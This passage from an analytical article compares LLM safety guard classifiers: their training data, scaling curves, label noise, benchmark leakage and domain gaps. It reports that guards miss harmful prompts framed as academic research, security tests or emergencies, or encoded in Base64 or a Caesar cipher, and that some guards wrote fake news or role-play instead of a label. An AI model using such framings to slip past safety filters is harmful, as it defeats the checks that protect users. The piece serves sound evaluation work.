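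The gains were much larger on replies (14 and 16 points) and on reasoning traces (16 and 25 points). A likely reason is that Qwen3Guard's developers collected replies that include the model's reasoning, which were rare when Ai2 trained WildGuard in 2024. Adding a few thousand such examples to WildGuard's training data might have closed much of the gap, but TRACE compares only finished guards, so it can't show whether that would have worked.

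The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows a bigger advantage on prompts, but most of it comes from how the model was scored. Qwen3Guard can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". Strict mode counts that answer as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The report uses whichever mode did better on each of seven English benchmarks, which gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average of 90.0, against 85.8 for WildGuard. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, and the lead shrinks from 4.2 points to about half a point.

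A much smaller model trained on WildGuard's data comes close as well. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter encoder on the WildGuardMix training set, with extra category labels from GPT-4.1. It averaged 87.7 on five prompt benchmarks, compared with 88.0 for WildGuard and 88.7 for Qwen3Guard 8B. The team works for the company that makes the encoder, and used these same benchmarks to choose its rule for combining the safety and category verdicts. With the safety verdict alone, the average was 87.0, which is still within two points of Qwen3Guard, a model with about 25 times as many parameters and 14 times as many training examples.

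The encoder did much worse than WildGuard on replies to XSTest prompts, scoring 74.3 to WildGuard's 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues found that its category classifier sometimes reacted to alarming words in harmless text.

### What the millions consist of

Much of Qwen3Guard's data extends its range of languages. The team machine-translated its original texts into 15 more languages, so many examples repeat the same case. English prompts make up 8.3% of the set (about 99,000 examples), and English replies another 13.6% (about 162,000). For a guard that screens English requests, the more relevant count is 99,000, which is close to the size of WildGuard's whole training set.

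People labelled only some of the data, and several versions of Qwen each labelled the rest. The team combined the models' answers by a vote, using a small human-labelled set as a reference. The safety labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled validation examples. The team also generated contrastive pairs, such as "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a cake".

The 2.8 million figure for YuFeng-XGuard needs more adjustment because it counts several versions of each training item. According to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the developers at Alibaba wrote each item into several instruction templates. They also split the judgment on each prompt-reply pair into separate judgments on the prompt and the reply. The paper gives no count of distinct texts.

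Its texts come from many public safety datasets, which define harm differently. A large model relabelled every text under one set of categories and wrote a reason for each label, and a second large model checked the results. Some labels flipped between safe and unsafe. The team removed part of this group, which it puts at about 10% of the data.

Both developers mostly used computing instead of human annotators, as in the synthetic-data experiments, but at a larger scale and in more languages. Their training sets therefore don't show that a guard needs a million human judgments.

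### Two guards on the same base model

Both 8-billion-parameter guards started from Qwen3-8B, so a difference in base model can't explain the differences in their scores. On TRACE, the guard trained on more than twice as many examples was no better on prompts, but it led by 2.5 points on replies and 8.5 on reasoning traces. *TRACE* suggests that more training data may explain these two gains, but warns that the comparison can't prove it.

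The results for the 0.6-billion-parameter versions weaken that explanation. YuFeng-XGuard led by 2.8 points on prompts and 4.8 on reasoning traces, but by only 0.1 on replies. If the volume of training data were the main cause, we would expect gains on the same kinds of text at both sizes. The small YuFeng-XGuard also learned by distillation from a specialised teacher, its own 8-billion-parameter version.

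The two training sets differ in more than size. YuFeng-XGuard was trained to explain its verdicts and follow changing policies. TRACE took its harmful prompts from S-Eval, which was also a main source of YuFeng-XGuard's training data and the basis for its categories. Some of TRACE's test prompts could therefore have been in YuFeng-XGuard's training set, and YuFeng-XGuard's definition of harm is closer to TRACE's than Qwen3Guard's is.

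Direct memorisation should help most on the prompts, but the larger YuFeng-XGuard had no lead there. The match in categories could still have helped on replies and reasoning traces. Octopus, a 14-billion-parameter guard trained on 200,000 S-Eval examples, fits this explanation. It scored 80.1 on reasoning traces, 4 points above Qwen3Guard 8B, with about a sixth as much training data. Its larger size may also have contributed.

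Training set size also does not predict the ranking on prompts. PolyGuard, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual guard, had the best score, 91.2. It was trained on 1.91 million examples and uses an older base model, Qwen2.5.

### The power law

Learning curves often roughly follow a power law:

error = a·n^(−b) + c.

Here n is the number of training examples, a sets the scale, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent b determines how quickly the error falls toward c. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error above c by 10^(−b), which leaves about 32% of it if b is 0.5 and about 79% if b is 0.1.

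The main results for Sreedhar and colleagues' reasoning guard provide an example. If we use 1 − F1 as a rough error, it was 0.172 with 500 examples and 0.158 with 5,000. Suppose first that c is zero. Then

b = log(0.172/0.158) / log(5,000/500) ≈ 0.037.

With an exponent this small, halving the error would take 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is more than 100 million times. The full training set had about 87,000 examples, or 17.4 times 5,000, so the predicted error is

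0.158 × 17.4^(−0.037) ≈ 0.142.

The observed error was 0.159, so the curve had flattened.

A value of c above zero fits this better. If c is 0.15, the error above that level falls from 0.022 at 500 examples to 0.008 at 5,000. This gives b ≈ 0.44 and predicts an error of 0.152 for the full set, which is closer but still too low. Both versions of the formula pass exactly through the first two points, so we can't tell from two training sizes where a curve will level off. The third point suggests that this guard's error had already levelled off by 5,000 examples.

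The exponent is also very uncertain. In the team's shorter runs, with five passes through the data, F1 varied between subsets of 500 examples with a standard deviation of 0.016. If the error at 500 examples had been one standard deviation lower, it would have been 0.156, and the improvement from 500 to 5,000 examples would have disappeared.

The five-pass runs, in which the smallest sets got too little training, give a very different exponent. Their error fell from 0.254 to 0.160 between 500 and 5,000 examples, so b ≈ 0.20 and the predicted error with the full set is 0.09, a little over half the error the team observed. A developer deciding whether to buy more labels should therefore train every model on the curve for a similar number of steps and use at least four or five training set sizes.

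The floor c depends on the combination of model, training labels and test. For instance, Alderete and colleagues' curves on Aegis 2.0 were still rising at 29,095 rows. A better base model or more consistent labels can lower the floor when more examples of the same kind can't.

### Label disagreement as a limit

Test labels contain errors, so even a perfect guard would score below 1. Aegis 2.0's annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Suppose this is the chance that two annotators give an item the same verdict, and that each independently gives the right one with probability q. Then

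q² + (1 − q)² = 0.74, so q ≈ 0.85.

A majority of three such annotators is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.94. On a test set that is half harmful, with label errors spread evenly over both classes, a perfect guard would have an F1 of 0.94 and an apparent error of 0.06.

The reasoning guard's error was 0.159, so random disagreement of this size would explain well under half of it. The true share could be larger, because annotators tend to err on the same ambiguous items. Aegis 2.0 is also only one of several sources in those benchmarks.

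Differences in policy between datasets are a further limit, and the evidence for this one is more direct. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 91.4 on the first Aegis test set and 68.8 on OpenAI Moderation. In loose mode, it scored 76.0 and 81.3. The model's answers were the same in both modes, and only the treatment of "controversial" changed. That moved the scores by 12 to 15 points in opposite directions because the two datasets set different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

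To create the "controversial" label, Qwen's developers split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with a higher share of safe examples and one with a higher share of unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the developers applied the "controversial" label to texts on which the two models disagreed.

Adding more examples labelled under one policy can't make a model agree with two test sets that contradict each other. A small set of labels from the operator's own traffic can be more useful, because the operator can use it to see which mode fits. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark raised Qwen3Guard's average by about 4 points, far more than its lead over WildGuard in either mode alone. An operator would have to choose without seeing the test labels.

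Random mistakes in the training labels partly cancel out as the dataset grows, but more data from the same teacher can't remove the teacher's errors that a guard learns.

### Ten guards on new prompts

High scores on public benchmarks may also overstate what large training sets achieve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The new prompts often present a request as academic research, a corporate security test or a customer's emergency.

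Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy also dropped the most, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

The raw accuracies exaggerate the fall for some guards. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, but only 7% of the new ones are. A guard that seldom flags anything therefore gets many public prompts right and hardly any new ones. We can estimate recall by assuming that each guard handles harmless prompts equally well in both sets. If h is the share of harmless prompts in a set and s is the guard's accuracy on them, then

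recall = (accuracy − h·s) / (1 − h).

The last two columns give these estimates for the nine guards whose separate results the paper reports:

| | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
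| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's recall barely changes, although its accuracy appears to fall by 26 points. Qwen3Guard does get much worse, with its estimated recall falling by about 60 points.

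Sampling error can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy, but it could explain Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's. For an accuracy p on the 145 new prompts, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/145), or about 8 points when p is near one half. With the smaller error on the public prompts included, the drops are 57 ± 8 points for Qwen3Guard and 6.5 ± 9 points for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Sampling error is also too large to distinguish the latter's accuracy on the new prompts from that of Llama Guard 3 1B or the larger Granite model.

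The Granite model's stability is also less impressive given that it blocked only 49.9% of all harmful prompts. It allowed 12.5%, and gave no usable verdict on the remaining third or more. It answered the request as a chatbot would in 11.1% of its outputs, and Nemotron Safety did so in 13.6%. Young describes cases where a guard wrote a fake news article or a role-play instead of a safety label. A guard with a classification head can't fail this way because it produces only scores.

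### Leakage or harder prompts?

Benchmark leakage happens when test examples, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The public prompts had been online for some time, and developers of large training sets tend to gather whatever safety data they can find. Leakage would explain why the guards with the highest public scores also had the largest drops, but this is weak evidence because guards with low scores had less room to fall.

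The new prompts differ from the public ones in more than their date. The examples of harmful requests include a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and a request for a late refund from a customer whose grandmother has died. One example of a borderline prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Many safety policies would allow that question, but the study counted 88% of the guards' verdicts on borderline prompts as missed harm.

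The annotators agreed almost perfectly on the new labels (kappa 0.89), which shows that they applied the study's definition consistently. But the guards may have learned a different definition, and some of the Qwen3Guard answers counted as errors would probably be correct under its own policy.

Across all ten guards, more than half of the verdicts on two well-known public jailbreak collections were also wrong, so familiarity had not made these prompts easy for guards in general. Harder prompts and a different definition of harm therefore seem likely to explain much of the fall, though leakage may also have contributed for the best guards. Young also says that the results don't prove leakage. A better test would compare a public benchmark with new prompts produced by the same procedure, so that the two sets differed only in age.

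Either way, the public scores were a poor guide to performance on these requests. Guards also did poorly on TRACE's encoded harmful prompts, which are written in Base64 or a Caesar cipher, so that other characters replace the original letters. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 43.5 and YuFeng-XGuard 8B had 48.4. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored 47.3, which suggests that they flagged everything. If so, even 2.8 million training examples gave a guard almost no advantage over blocking every encoded message.

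### Specialised domains and model size

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from written rules, shows where general safety training leaves gaps. It is unrelated to the PolyGuard model above. The researchers collected more than 150 policies from eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. Language models then generated texts that break a particular rule, and matching texts that mention the same subject without breaking it. The benchmark has over 100,000 examples, about half of them harmful.

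The same guard could do well in one domain and badly in another. WildGuard's F1 was 86.5 in finance and 55.0 on code. Llama Guard 4 scored 62 to 66 on social media and 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act. ShieldGemma 2B scored zero in finance and law because it caught none of the violations. No single number of training examples could summarise such a guard's ability, since it starts close to zero on each rule it has never learned.

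Successive versions of Llama Guard improved mainly by covering more kinds of harmful content. On rules from Instagram, average F1 rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for the fourth. F1 on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69, while F1 on hate speech, which earlier versions already covered well, fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth.

Kang and colleagues also report that smaller guards sometimes score higher than larger ones. Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.485 with 1 billion parameters and 0.423 with 8 billion. Granite Guardian averaged 0.774 with 3 billion and 0.749 with 5 billion.

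The Llama Guard comparison is misleading, however. In nearly every domain, the smaller model's recall was close to 50%, and its F1 implies a precision of about 50% too. Random guessing would give the same result on a test set that is half harmful. The larger model did better than chance, with a precision of about 80% on social media messages, but it flagged too little, so its F1 was lower. On TRACE's prompts, it scored 25 points higher than the smaller model.

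The Granite result is more credible. The 3-billion-parameter version scored clearly higher than the larger one in finance (90.4 against 85.0) and law (80.2 against 66.8), but lower in human resources and cybersecurity. The finance scores imply that the larger model was right 99% of the time when it flagged something, compared with 95% for the smaller one, but that it caught only 74% of violations, while the smaller one caught 86%. Lowering the larger model's threshold for flagging might have removed some or all of that difference.
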